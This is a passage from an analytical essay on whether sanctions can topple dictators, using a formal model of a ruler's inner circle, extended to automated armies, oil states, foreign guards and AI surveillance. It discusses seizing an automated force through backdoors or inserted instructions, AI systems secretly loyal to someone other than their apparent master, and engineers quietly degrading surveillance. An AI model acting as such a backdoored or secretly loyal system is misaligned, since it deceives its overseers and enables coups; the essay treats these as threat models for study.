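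The most serious known challenge to Isaias in those years came on 21 January 2013, when about 100 soldiers with tanks occupied the information ministry in the capital, Asmara. They made the director of state television read out a statement demanding that the government release political prisoners and bring the unimplemented constitution into force. The station soon went off the air. The army surrounded the building with tanks, and within about 12 hours the mutineers had withdrawn and programmes had resumed, as Reporters Without Borders' *What really happened at Asmara’s ministry of (dis)information?* recounts. Crisis Group's *Eritrea* (2013) described the rest of the armed forces as quiet, with no shots fired.

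Accounts differ on who led the mutiny. Human Rights Watch names a brigadier general and three colonels, while the Institute for Security Studies' *Where is Eritrea heading?* (2013) reported that the leaders were apparently junior officers. Wong and colleagues call it a coup attempt and say that high-ranking generals and, at first, the defence minister supported it. UN sanctions listed senior people, so they could have prompted a plot among generals. They are a less likely motive for junior officers, who had no foreign accounts to lose.

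Either way, the mutineers asked for a constitution and the release of prisoners, and Eritreans had wanted both since long before 2009. People on the sanctions lists also had some protection. One expert told Wong and colleagues that those listed "were allowed to smuggle to keep their loyalties". Many senior figures had fought beside Isaias in the war of independence, which may have bound them to him more than money did. Eritreans who would not put up with his rule often left. Human Rights Watch cites a UN figure of more than 305,000 refugees in a decade, over 5 percent of the population.

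On 18 September 2026, the United States lifted its sanctions on Eritrea with Isaias still president. AFP's *US lifts sanctions on Eritrea, with eye on Red Sea* (2026) attributes the decision to American interests in the region. Eritrea's information minister said the sanctions had considerably damaged the country, as Getachew (2026) reported in *US lifts sanctions targeting Eritrea's ruling party and the military*. It would be unfair to count them as a failed attempt to remove Isaias, because they concerned wars in the region, not Eritrea's internal politics, as Johar (2026) points out in *Washington’s Eritrea Reset*.

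The sanctions may even have helped Isaias. Woldegiorgis (2026), in *Eritrea's Coming Crisis?*, argues that the elite around him may start to compete for power now that the sanctions have gone. It is too early to tell whether this forecast is right, but if it is, foreign pressure had been holding the inner circle together.

### Where machines could have changed the outcome

Five chosen cases cannot show how often sanctions work. Four of these rulers fell, but journalists and historians are drawn to dramatic falls, and many other rulers have stayed in power through years of sanctions with little written about them. Nobody can say how many of Assad's soldiers would have fought if Syria had not been sanctioned and its currency had held its value. Witnesses also have their own interests, and a deserter has good reason to blame his pay and his officers.

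The cases help identify whom each ruler depended on at the decisive moment. Assad depended on conscripts and generals who wouldn't fight. Hunger doesn't make machines desert, so an automated army might have held Aleppo for longer. Someone would still have had to direct it, and Assad had left much of that work to Iranians and Hezbollah.

Isaias also depended on human enforcers in 2013, but the soldiers outside the ministry did not join the mutineers inside. If they had, he might have fallen that day. If machines had replaced both groups of soldiers, there would have been no mutiny.

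It is less certain that automation would have protected Trujillo. It could have kept some officers out of the conspiracy by leaving them without troops, weapons or access to him. But politicians also took part, and the plotters needed to get close to him only once.

Amin lost power to the Tanzanian army and Maduro to an American raid. Perfectly obedient machines would have saved them only if the machines had also been strong enough to stop those forces. Maduro's inner circle was still largely intact when he was captured, but its loyalty did not protect him.

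Of the four falls, Assad's offers the best evidence that sanctions contributed, because they helped impoverish the soldiers who later deserted. It is also the one that automated enforcement would have been most likely to delay or prevent.

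## A formal model of sanctions on the inner circle, with and without automation

When the rebels reached Aleppo in 2024, Assad's officers could fight for him, go home or turn on him. Wong and colleagues built a formal model of this choice for people under foreign sanctions. In the model, sanctions can lead a ruler to give these people less power or more, depending on how much the ruler trusts them. Putting illustrative numbers into the model also gives a rough idea of what happens when the ruler no longer needs them much.

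### Serving, rebelling or walking away

The model treats the inner circle as a single person, the insider. The ruler moves first and gives the insider an amount of power, *x*, between 0 and 1. Power here means anything that would help the insider put down an uprising, such as troops or the authority to give orders. The ruler then faces a challenge from the masses, and the insider picks one of three options.

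An insider who serves raises the ruler's chance of survival from *a* to *a* + *bx*. If the ruler survives, the insider receives a reward β but loses *s* to sanctions, so serving is worth (*a* + *bx*)(β − *s*). A coup succeeds with probability *cx* and brings a prize α, so it is worth *cx*α. Walking away is worth γ, regardless of the insider's power.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1.5, β is 1, γ is 0.2, *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1. A ruler alone then has a 40 percent chance of surviving, and a ruler with a fully empowered and willing insider has a 90 percent chance. A fully empowered insider who attempts a coup always succeeds.

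The cost *s* appears only in the value of serving, so the model assumes that senders stop punishing people who leave the ruler or overthrow him. Senders sometimes do. In May 2019 the United States lifted sanctions on a former high-ranking Venezuelan official who had broken with Maduro, three months after imposing them, according to Orrick's *OFAC lifts sanctions on former high-ranking Venezuelan official* (2019). If insiders expect to stay on the list whatever they do, sanctions give them no reason to leave.

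### The breaking point

The troops that help an insider defeat a crowd also help in a coup. In the example, each extra 0.1 of power adds 0.15 to the value of a coup but at most 0.05 to the value of serving. An insider who cares only about the payoff will therefore rebel if the ruler hands over too much power. Without sanctions, serving and rebelling are worth the same when 0.4 + 0.5*x* = 1.5*x*, so *x* = 0.4. A ruler who hands over no more than that keeps the insider's service and, at 0.4, survives with probability 0.6.

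Sanctions make serving the ruler less attractive and leave the value of a coup unchanged, so the ruler has to limit insiders' power more tightly. If *s* is 0.3, an insider with power of 0.3 gets about 0.39 from serving and 0.45 from a coup, and so rebels. To prevent this, the ruler has to cut the insider's power to 0.24.

The ruler can't go on cutting forever, because an insider with little power and a heavy personal cost would rather leave. A coup is worth exactly as much as walking away when *cx*α = γ, or *x* = γ/(*c*α). Suppose the ruler gives the insider that much power. Serving is then worth (*a* + *b*γ/(*c*α))(β − *s*). If this is less than γ, no amount of power will make the insider serve. With less power the insider walks away, and with more the insider rebels. Setting the two values equal and solving for *s* gives the breaking point:

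*s*\* = β − γ/(*a* + *b*γ/(*c*α)).

In the example, γ/(*c*α) is about 0.13, so the term in brackets is about 0.47 and *s*\* is 0.57. Sanctions have to destroy more than half of the reward for serving before the ruler loses a disloyal insider altogether.

The breaking point depends heavily on what happens to an insider who leaves. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.3, perhaps by offering asylum, lowers the breaking point to 0.40, while lowering γ to 0.05 raises it to 0.88. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, suggests why γ might differ between armies. Competent militaries often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little motive to save the ruler. They become loyal only when they face a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime, because officers who expect to be executed after a revolution will tolerate having their bank accounts frozen.

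### Why trust matters

The ruler doesn't know whether the insider is loyal. In the model, a loyal insider serves no matter how much they lose by it, while a disloyal one takes whichever option leaves them best off. In the same example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the insider is loyal.

Without sanctions, loyalty makes no difference in this case. The ruler sets *x* at 0.4, both types serve, and the ruler survives with probability 0.60.

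Once sanctions pass the breaking point, the ruler has two sensible choices. One is to cut the insider's power to 0.13, so that a disloyal insider walks away instead of rebelling. The ruler then survives with probability 0.47 if the insider is loyal and 0.40 if not, an average of about 0.42. The other is to give the insider full power, in which case the ruler survives with probability 0.90 if the insider is loyal and 0 if not. That average is only 0.27, so a ruler this distrustful cuts the insider's power.

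The gamble looks better to a ruler who trusts the insider more. If the insider has a 60 percent chance of being loyal, the ruler survives with probability 0.44 by being cautious and 0.54 by gambling. Without sanctions, the same ruler would have limited the insider's power to 0.4, because that gave a survival probability of 0.60. Severe sanctions thus lead the ruler to give the insider more power and accept a 40 percent chance of a coup.

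With these values, the ruler switches from caution to the gamble when the chance of loyalty passes 48 percent. Above 67 percent, the ruler hands over full power even without sanctions, so sanctions change neither the insider's power nor the ruler's prospects.

Wong and colleagues expect liberalisation where rulers delegate less, and coups and repression where they delegate more. The invented example also shows why coup statistics can miss much of the pressure on a ruler. The distrustful ruler's chance of survival falls by 18 percentage points, none of it because of coups, since a disloyal insider goes home and leaves the ruler to face the crowd without help. Only the more trusting ruler risks a coup, and that ruler's chance of survival falls by just 6 points.

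The model has had little testing. Wong and colleagues illustrate it with Eritrea and Venezuela, where nobody can measure a ruler's trust directly. A researcher who sees a ruler purge generals will probably conclude that the ruler distrusted them, so the case will fit the theory almost automatically. Hertie School's *Targeted sanctions and authoritarian elites* describes an earlier version with a more ambitious test, using data on all 205 people whom the European Union sanctioned over Zimbabwe.

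That version also followed the ruler and the inner circle over time. Sanctions hurt the people on the list, so those people can show their loyalty by continuing to serve. This can stabilise the regime. In the example, a ruler who survives severe sanctions and still has the insider's help learns that the insider is loyal, and can then give the insider full power. The ruler survives the next challenge with probability 0.90, compared with 0.60 before any sanctions.

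This would fit Langer's finding that coups are most likely soon after sanctions begin. However, a patient plotter could accept a year or two of sanctions to win the ruler's trust, then rebel with far more troops.

### Replacing the insider with machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how security forces can restrain a government by refusing orders, and by overthrowing it or letting others do so. Automation weakens both restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator with loyal automated forces would no longer have to keep a coalition of supporters satisfied.

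In Wong and colleagues' formulas, such a ruler has a high *a*, because machines can defeat a crowd without the insider, and a low *b*, because the insider's help adds little. Wong and colleagues did not model automation, so the figures for the automated case, like those in the example, come from a new calculation. It sets *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.05 and keeps every other value the same, including the 30 percent chance of loyalty. Nobody has measured these values for any real regime.

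| Cost of sanctions to the insider | Insider's power, human enforcers | Ruler's survival, human enforcers | Insider's power, automated | Ruler's survival, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The automated ruler's chance of survival falls by about 3 percentage points, compared with 18 for the ruler who needs human enforcers. Automation also raises the severity of sanctions at which the insider abandons the ruler from 0.57 to 0.79, because the insider collects the reward only if the ruler survives, and the automated ruler almost certainly will.

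A low *b* protects the ruler from sanctions on insiders, but the ruler also needs a high *a* for protection from everyone else. Suppose a dictator stops relying on the generals and dismisses them before the machines work well, so that *a* is still 0.4 but *b* is 0.05. Severe sanctions then lower the chance of survival only from 0.41 to 0.40. This ruler is even less sensitive to sanctions on the inner circle, but a crowd will probably win anyway.

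With partial automation (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.15), severe sanctions still lower survival from 0.89 to 0.81, a drop of a little under half the original loss.

Automation also nearly removes the case in which sanctions make a ruler delegate too much. With the first set of automated values, the ruler would have to be about 96 percent sure of the insider's loyalty for full delegation to be worth the risk. Almost any such ruler would respond to sanctions by cutting the insider's power.

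Wong and colleagues see that response as a step towards liberalisation in a human-run regime, because a ruler who delegates less has less capacity to repress. A ruler with automated enforcement can take power away from the generals and keep that capacity, because it lies in the machines. Sanctions could then produce the same purge without any political opening, and a sender who wanted a concession or some restraint would gain nothing.

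The model leaves out compensation of the kind Davis studied, but it gives a rough estimate of its value to each ruler. Paying just enough to bring the insider's losses back to the breaking point gains a ruler with human enforcers about 4.7 points of survival, and a ruler with automated enforcement about 0.5 points.

### An insider who can seize the machines

In the model so far, an insider with no power has no chance of staging a coup. That assumption is reasonable for a general, who needs soldiers to follow orders, but less so for someone who maintains the software of an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to take over such a force, including backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyber-attacks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that an AI system could be secretly loyal to someone other than its apparent master.

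Suppose the insider has a 30 percent chance of seizing the machines no matter how little power the ruler has delegated. The prize is still 1.5, so an attempt is worth 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.45, which is more than walking away is worth. If the ruler has delegated nothing, serving is worth 0.95(1 − *s*), which drops below 0.45 when *s* passes 0.53. Above that threshold, a disloyal insider tries to seize the machines. Delegating a little power raises the threshold by less than 0.01, and delegating a lot makes an ordinary coup more attractive.

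If the attempt fails, assume the ruler still has the machines and has a 95 percent chance of surviving the crowd. With a 30 percent chance that the insider is loyal, the ruler's overall chance of survival is 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Severe sanctions now lower the automated ruler's chance of survival by 23 percentage points, a larger drop than for the ruler with human enforcers.

The result depends on how hard the machines are to steal. The table assumes that the ruler delegates nothing once sanctions are severe.

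| Insider's chance of seizing the machines | Sanctions at which a disloyal insider stops serving | What the insider does | Ruler's survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | Walks away | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | Attempts a seizure | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | Attempts a seizure | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | Attempts a seizure | 0.62 |

If a seizure has less than about a 13 percent chance of succeeding, a disloyal insider does better by walking away, and the ruler is nearly as safe as before. If the chance is above about 63 percent, the insider would attempt a seizure even without sanctions.

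These figures may understate how tempting a coup is. In their model of coups, McMahon and Slantchev stress that whoever overthrows a ruler must then defeat the ruler's enemies. A plotter who captures a working automated army has much less to fear from them, so the prize may be larger than 1.5. If it is 2, a disloyal insider with a 30 percent chance of success attempts a coup once sanctions pass 0.37.

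However, 30 percent is a low chance of loyalty for someone with access to the controls. A ruler with only five engineers could watch each of them constantly, while a ruler with a thousand officers has to tolerate some whose loyalty is doubtful. If the insider with access is 95 percent likely to be loyal, the ruler's chance of survival under severe sanctions is about 94 percent.

A sender would also have to identify the right person. Sanctions lists usually name ministers, commanders and rich businesspeople, whose roles are public. The person able to take over a drone force might be a technician unknown to foreign ministries. Sanctions on a minister who can't control the drones would have only the small effect calculated earlier.

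### Sanctions that end when the ruler falls

A sender can turn insiders against a ruler by imposing personal losses on them or by promising the whole country relief under someone else. In the selectorate calculation at the start, halving the ruler's budget did not affect supporters' loyalty, because it also halved what a rival could offer. If the sender will lift sanctions for the rival, the rival can offer more than the ruler, so the cut does weaken loyalty.

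A more recent bargaining model also ties sanctions to who holds office. The ruler has a budget of 1 and faces a rival, either a faction inside the regime or a rebel group outside it. Sanctions take a share *s* of the budget for as long as the ruler stays. The ruler offers the rival part of what is left, and the rival accepts or fights. Fighting costs each side *f*. The rival wins a fight with probability *p*, and the sender then drops the sanctions.

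Fighting is worth *p* − *f* to the rival, however severe the sanctions are, because a victorious rival governs without them. The ruler has to offer at least that much to keep the peace, out of a budget of 1 − *s*. Two things can go wrong:

- The ruler can't afford the offer. This happens when *s* is greater than 1 − *p* + *f*.
- The ruler can afford the offer but would rather fight than give away most of a shrunken budget. This happens when *s* is greater than 2*f*/*p*.

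Suppose a rival has a 40 percent chance of winning and fighting costs 0.1. The rival then wants 0.3. If sanctions take 40 percent of the budget, the ruler has 0.6 left and keeps 0.3 after paying the rival. Fighting would leave an average of 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.26, so the ruler pays. If sanctions take 60 percent, paying leaves only 0.1 and fighting leaves 0.14, so the ruler fights. The ruler switches from paying to fighting at 50 percent, and beyond 70 percent has too little left to pay the rival.

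In this model, sanctions cause the ruler and the rival to fight when they would otherwise have made a deal, without changing the balance of forces between them. The ruler may well win that fight, so the model explains how sanctions cause violence, but only sometimes how they remove a ruler.

The Dominican Republic after Trujillo's death is a good example of the promise at work. In January 1962 an air force general, Rodríguez Echavarría, arrested several members of the new Council of State, which was preparing elections. Washington threatened to withhold aid and an increase in the sugar quota unless the council returned to power. Within two days another military faction had arrested the general and restored the council. The officers had other reasons to dislike him, but they knew the country would get the aid and the larger quota only if he went.

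Iraq fits the model less well. Saddam Hussein's opponents made at least eight serious attempts to overthrow him between 1991 and 1999, and all failed. In the model, a weak opposition settles for a small payment because it has little to gain from revolt. That would explain an absence of revolts better than a series of failed ones. Perhaps some plotters overestimated their chances, which the model rules out by assuming that everyone knows *p*.

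Automation affects this model through *p*. If machines cut the rival's chance of winning from 40 to 20 percent, sanctions must take 90 percent of the budget to start a fight, up from 50. If the chance is 10 percent or less, fighting isn't worth its cost even to a rival who would inherit a country free of sanctions. The ruler then doesn't need to offer anything, whatever the level of sanctions.

Like the seizure calculation, this assumes that machines make the ruler stronger against everyone. But a rival who could turn the machines against the ruler might have a better chance than any rebel army, and the promise of sanctions relief would make taking power more valuable.

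The promise also has to be believable. If the sender would keep sanctions worth 20 percent of the budget on the new government, the level needed to start the fight in the first example rises from 50 to 70 percent. Lasting damage has a similar effect. If half of the loss would continue after the sanctions ended, because factories had closed or customers had gone elsewhere, the sanctions would have to take 87.5 percent. By this reasoning, a sender who wants insiders to act should avoid doing lasting damage to the economy they would take over.

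The model's main version also assumes that the sender has no dispute with the successor. Washington's treatment of Venezuela in 2026 suggests that the successor needn't differ much from the old ruler. A Senate Foreign Relations Committee *Joint letter to Secretaries Rubio and Bessent regarding Venezuela sanctions* (2026) complained that Delcy Rodríguez had won sanctions relief without significant changes to the leadership that had carried out the repression. DW reports that she had been complying with President Donald Trump's demands to open the energy industry to American companies. An ambitious vice president elsewhere could conclude that replacing the ruler and cooperating with Washington would be enough to win relief. That would strengthen the incentive to remove a ruler but give the successor little reason to govern differently.

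### Conspirators, foreign armies and spare parts

Both models treat a group as a single actor, so they leave out how commanders' uncertainty about what the others will do can keep them from defecting. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) considers how insiders' uncertainty about keeping their places after a coup changes how much the ruler has to offer them. Automation could reduce either uncertainty for plotters. If one engineer is enough to seize power, that engineer does not need the agreement of other conspirators and, by controlling the machines afterwards, is hard to discard.

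Neither model includes foreign invasion, which ended the rule of both Amin and Maduro. Both also assume a fixed reward for serving, although a proud official may value a place in the government more after a foreign power has insulted it. That would raise β and partly offset *s*.

For an automated ruler, the most important omission in Wong and colleagues' model is the effect of sanctions on *a*, the ruler's chance of defeating a crowd alone. Sanctions in the model hurt only the insider, and *a* stays the same however long they last. This is a poor description of an embargo on the chips, batteries and replacement parts that an automated police force would use up, though it may be acceptable for sanctions that freeze a minister's bank account. In the first automated calculation, severe sanctions on the insider reduced the ruler's chance of survival by 3 percentage points. If shortages also lowered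 *a* from 0.95 to 0.80, the total reduction would be 18 points, the same as for the ruler who depended on human enforcers.

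## Rulers who already need few taxpayers or local enforcers

No ruler has had an automated force like the one in the calculations above, which could defeat a crowd 95 percent of the time. But some rulers have lived mainly on oil money instead of taxes, and others have hired foreigners to protect them from their own people. Many police forces also use AI to find suspects. Each case resembles one part of an automated regime and offers some evidence of what foreign pressure could do to such a regime.

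### Oil money and the survival of dictators

In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy described "rentier states", whose governments receive large payments directly from foreign individuals, companies or governments. His example was Iran. He was most interested in oil payments, because a country can produce oil almost separately from the rest of its economy. At the end of his essay, he briefly remarked that a government with enough of this income can expand without taxing its citizens, so it depends on them less and has more money to buy off organised groups or repress critics. Smith and Waldner trace a large literature back to this remark in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

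Iran had a revolution in 1979. The Shah had plenty of oil money and a large army, but the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that his reliance on oil had left him without any independent social class as an ally. His oil income also depended on workers' cooperation more than it seemed to, and exports fell sharply when Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978.

Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* that oil wealth usually helps dictators by lowering the risk that a rival autocratic group will take power. They compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries, such as Saudi Arabia's long history of monarchy, wouldn't count as effects of oil. Dictatorships with more oil income also spent more on their armed forces, which may deter coups.

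Wright, Frantz and Geddes found that oil protects rulers from rivals, partly, it seems, because rulers spend more on the army. Oil discoveries also seem to help dictators more by delaying attacks on them than by making those attacks fail, perhaps because rivals who get a share of the money prefer to wait. If oil helped rulers mainly through the freedom from taxpayers that Mahdavy described, its clearest effect should instead be to reduce popular pressure for democracy.

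An oil ruler is a poor model of a ruler who needs no inner circle, because oil money lets a ruler keep more generals contented, whereas automation would let a ruler manage with fewer generals.

Smith and Waldner doubt that oil has any general effect on democracy. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic while those in the Middle East have remained autocratic, and the record in Africa and Southeast Asia is mixed. They argue that almost all the evidence for a political "resource curse" comes from the big oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even this evidence suffers from survivorship bias. A dataset of countries contains only those that stayed independent. If oil helped some tiny principalities avoid absorption by a larger neighbour, the data will include these rich monarchies but no poor ones to compare them with. When Smith and Waldner corrected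 for this bias, they found no evidence of a resource curse.

Both findings can be right. Oil could help a dictator hold off rival strongmen without making dictatorship more common, because a country stays autocratic when one strongman replaces another.

### Income that outsiders can cut off

Personalist rulers already depend little on their citizens' taxes. Many rely instead on aid and trade, which foreigners can stop. Most oil income also comes from abroad. Escribà-Folch and Wright found that sanctions were less destabilising for rulers with more oil income, but the difference was not statistically significant. Too few rulers in such data lose office to show whether oil offers substantial protection or none.

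A ruler who relies more on foreign income isn't necessarily more vulnerable to sanctions. Suppose two rulers each have to spend 30 a year on their inner circle and guards. One collects 10 in taxes and receives 30 in aid. The other collects 10 in taxes and earns 90 from oil. If sanctions halve both rulers' foreign income, the first has 25 left and can't pay everyone. The second loses three times as much but still has 55, because the oil ruler had far more to spare, despite getting a larger share of the budget from abroad. If sanctions stopped all foreign income, both rulers would be left with 10, too little to pay everyone.

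Sanctions rarely stop all oil exports, because someone will usually buy at a discount. Iraq's neighbours did so throughout the embargo. But the ruler can't command those buyers or the tankers' owners and insurers.

Some foreigners also have a reason to protect the ruler. Lee (2021), in *Petro-friends*, argues that foreign ownership of a country's oil sector makes its leader more likely to survive and leads to more military interventions. One likely reason is that the foreign company and its home government stand to lose if the leader falls. A government whose companies run the wells can do the regime great damage by ordering them to leave, but it has to weigh that against the companies' losses.

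Doing without taxpayers therefore protects a ruler from foreign pressure only if outsiders can't cut off the income that replaces taxes.

### The "intelligence curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the argument about oil to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They start from the idea that governments and companies invest in people partly because productive people bring in money. Suppose a government spends $1,000 on a student's education and later collects an extra $1,500 in tax. If AI does the same work more cheaply and the extra tax falls to $500, a ruler interested only in revenue will close the school. The ruler's money now comes from AI systems, as an oil ruler's comes from wells. Citizens lose bargaining power because a strike or a refusal to pay taxes now does the ruler less harm.

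Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is inevitable. They propose preventing AI disasters by technical means, spreading AI tools that make people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions.

Smith and Waldner's work gives one reason to doubt the comparison with oil states. If most oil producers outside the Arabian Peninsula have not followed the pattern, a government that can do without its citizens' taxes doesn't always neglect or oppress them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still spends heavily on health and education. Smith and Waldner argue that institutions and political coalitions largely determine what happens in oil states, and those might matter just as much in a country funded by AI.

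However, AI could be worse than oil. Even the richest oil state needs teachers, clerks, soldiers and police, and many of its citizens earn their living in those jobs. AI might do that work instead. The record of oil states would then understate the danger, because no oil ruler has been able to govern with so few people.

Drago and Laine's argument is also mainly about how rulers would treat their people, and it doesn't show that such rulers could resist foreign pressure. A dictator who closes the schools because AI earns all the country's money may be selling AI services to foreign customers, who can stop buying.

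The AI itself may also belong to foreigners. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, points out that most autocracies can't build the most advanced systems and will have to rent them. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the United Arab Emirates' flagship AI project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models of another American company, Anthropic. The company shut the models off for everyone until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

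That order shows how quickly a government can end access to a rented system, although it wasn't a sanction on a dictator. If Lee's argument about oil also applies to AI, an American-run data centre could give Washington both a reason to protect the ruler who hosts it and a way to pressure them. A ruler can avoid such a cut-off by running a downloadable model on computers inside the country, but still has to obtain the computers.

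A long embargo could also do more lasting damage to an AI economy than to an oil field. A ruler who can't sell oil this year can leave it in the ground and sell it later, but computer chips wear out and become obsolete whether or not anyone uses them.

### Hired foreign guards

Rulers have long hired foreign soldiers, partly because a foreigner is unlikely to have relatives in the crowd or a following among local politicians. Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest device for preventing coups. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard. In 2011, the year of the Arab uprisings, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, an American security contractor, to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts.

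The battalion depended on the crown prince's money and on a foreign contractor's ability to find recruits. Sanctions could have affected both. Foreign soldiers need banks to send their wages home, and their own governments can forbid them to enlist. But the Emirates were not under sanctions, and no mass uprising took place there in 2011, so the battalion never had to show whether it would fire on a crowd.

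In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 of Iran's provinces joined the largest protests since the revolution. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) states that the regime survived by extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The paper doesn't specify how much of the violence the militias carried out, so Iran's own forces might have been enough without them. Still, the government would have had less reason to bring in foreigners if it had expected all its own men to obey.

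A ruler with foreign guards worries less about local loyalties but depends on decisions made abroad. Many of Assad's Iranian advisers and most of Hezbollah's fighters left Syria in 2024 because their commanders needed them elsewhere or thought the country had become too dangerous, not because anyone had bribed them or turned them against him.

A maker of police robots could hold a similar position. It couldn't recall the machines, but it could refuse to send parts or software updates. The machines might be less reliable than soldiers in one respect. A drone force that relies on software running in a foreign data centre could stop working the same day it lost access to it, whereas a battalion whose contractor stops paying can go on using its rifles for weeks while the ruler looks for money.

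The comparison also fails because foreign guards, unlike machines that work as intended, can take bribes, refuse an order or decide that a losing ruler isn't worth dying for. They can also change sides, which is dangerous because they live close to the ruler.

### Finding opponents with AI

Governments have so far automated the search for opponents much more than the use of force against them. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites research published in March that found 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. The head of Russia's Investigative Committee has announced that software can now search terabytes of video for faces and has identified hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*.

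Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising someone the police already want. They think it is far worse at picking out unknown opponents from a whole population, because there are so few of them. If a fraction *p* of the population are real threats, and the system flags a fraction *r* of the threats and a fraction *f* of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who are real threats is

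*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In an example from Anastasopoulos and Lian, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It flags nearly all ten but also about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a threat. The police can raise the threshold for flagging someone, but then they miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". The table compares their example with two invented alternatives.

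| System | Threats flagged, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check, 99 percent accurate | 10 | 10,000 |
| Higher threshold, which flags 60 percent of threats and 0.01 percent of others | 6 | 100 |
| Two independent checks, each 99 percent accurate | 10 | 100 |

More computing power can change the error rate but not the number of dissidents, so Anastasopoulos and Lian are only partly right that it can't change this arithmetic. The last row shows how much a second check could help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two systems trained on the same data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

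They also argue that human review would create a bottleneck. In a country of 100 million people, a single scan with the 99 percent system would flag about a million. If each case took an hour to review and a reviewer worked 1,800 hours a year, the police would need about 560 reviewers for a year, or about 6,700 if they repeated the scan every month. A large dictatorship could employ that many. A ruler could also give the work to other AI systems, but they might repeat the original errors.

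A more lasting difficulty is that people change their behavior when they know they are being watched. They invent code words, leave their phones at home and move their conversations to private channels. Officials also distort the data to suit their superiors, by hiding unrest or exaggerating threats. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the summary of an experiment with data on censorship in China. The AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when a ruler would need it most, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

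Opponents can use AI too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes AI as a tool for organising and for exposing corruption, as well as for repression.

How much these errors matter depends on what the ruler has to fear. Anastasopoulos and Lian think false alarms are harmful because they create grievances, and cite China's Covid-19 "health codes", whose colour (green, yellow or red) determined whether a person could travel or enter a public place. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. That November, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks. The economic strain of the lockdowns also contributed to that decision.

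A ruler with a reliable automated army would have less to fear from such anger and could tolerate many more false alarms. Missed threats would still be dangerous. Trujillo's police broke up the large conspiracies against him, but a small one killed him. An engineer who has told nobody about a plan to seize the machines may leave nothing for a surveillance system to find.

### The people who still carry out orders

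Once a surveillance system has found an opponent, someone has to act. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that surveillance does not remove a dictator's dependence on enforcers, who can shirk, disobey or change sides. Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it in public. The cameras also did not prevent the protests of January 2026, which the regime put down with guns.

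China has some of the most extensive surveillance in the world, but its control still depends on a dense network of human intermediaries, according to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026).

AI may nevertheless make human enforcers more obedient. Civil servants can resist illegal orders partly because politicians can't see everything they do. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI is removing this protection by combining records once kept in separate systems, so that leaders can find and punish officials they consider disloyal. The same method could presumably work on police officers, in which case a ruler could reduce the risk of disobedience long before machines could make arrests.

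Officials can resist being watched. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. A ruler who still needs such officials can't ignore their objections.

Rulers have more ambitious plans for automating office work. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. These are still plans, and they mostly concern people who handle documents. Arrests are harder to automate because, unlike issuing permits, they usually require physical action.

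Lian's argument depends on people having to do the physical work. Armed drones could weaken it, but they still need crews. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took at least 168 people, including maintenance crews and the analysts who watched its video. Since then, better software has probably reduced the number of analysts more than the number of mechanics. Small attack drones need far fewer people each. If every drone needed a pilot and one helper, flying 1,000 at once would take 2,000 people. If software let one person supervise 20 drones, 50 supervisors could control all 1,000, though others would still have to charge, arm and repair them.

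A ruler could pay and watch 50 supervisors more easily than 2,000 crew members. But each supervisor would control 20 drones, so one supervisor's refusal or betrayal would matter more.

The same is true of the engineers who maintain the software. Gunitsky argues that their work is too technical for the ruler to check, so they could secretly delay a warning, degrade a camera feed or change which threats the system reports. He and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guard.

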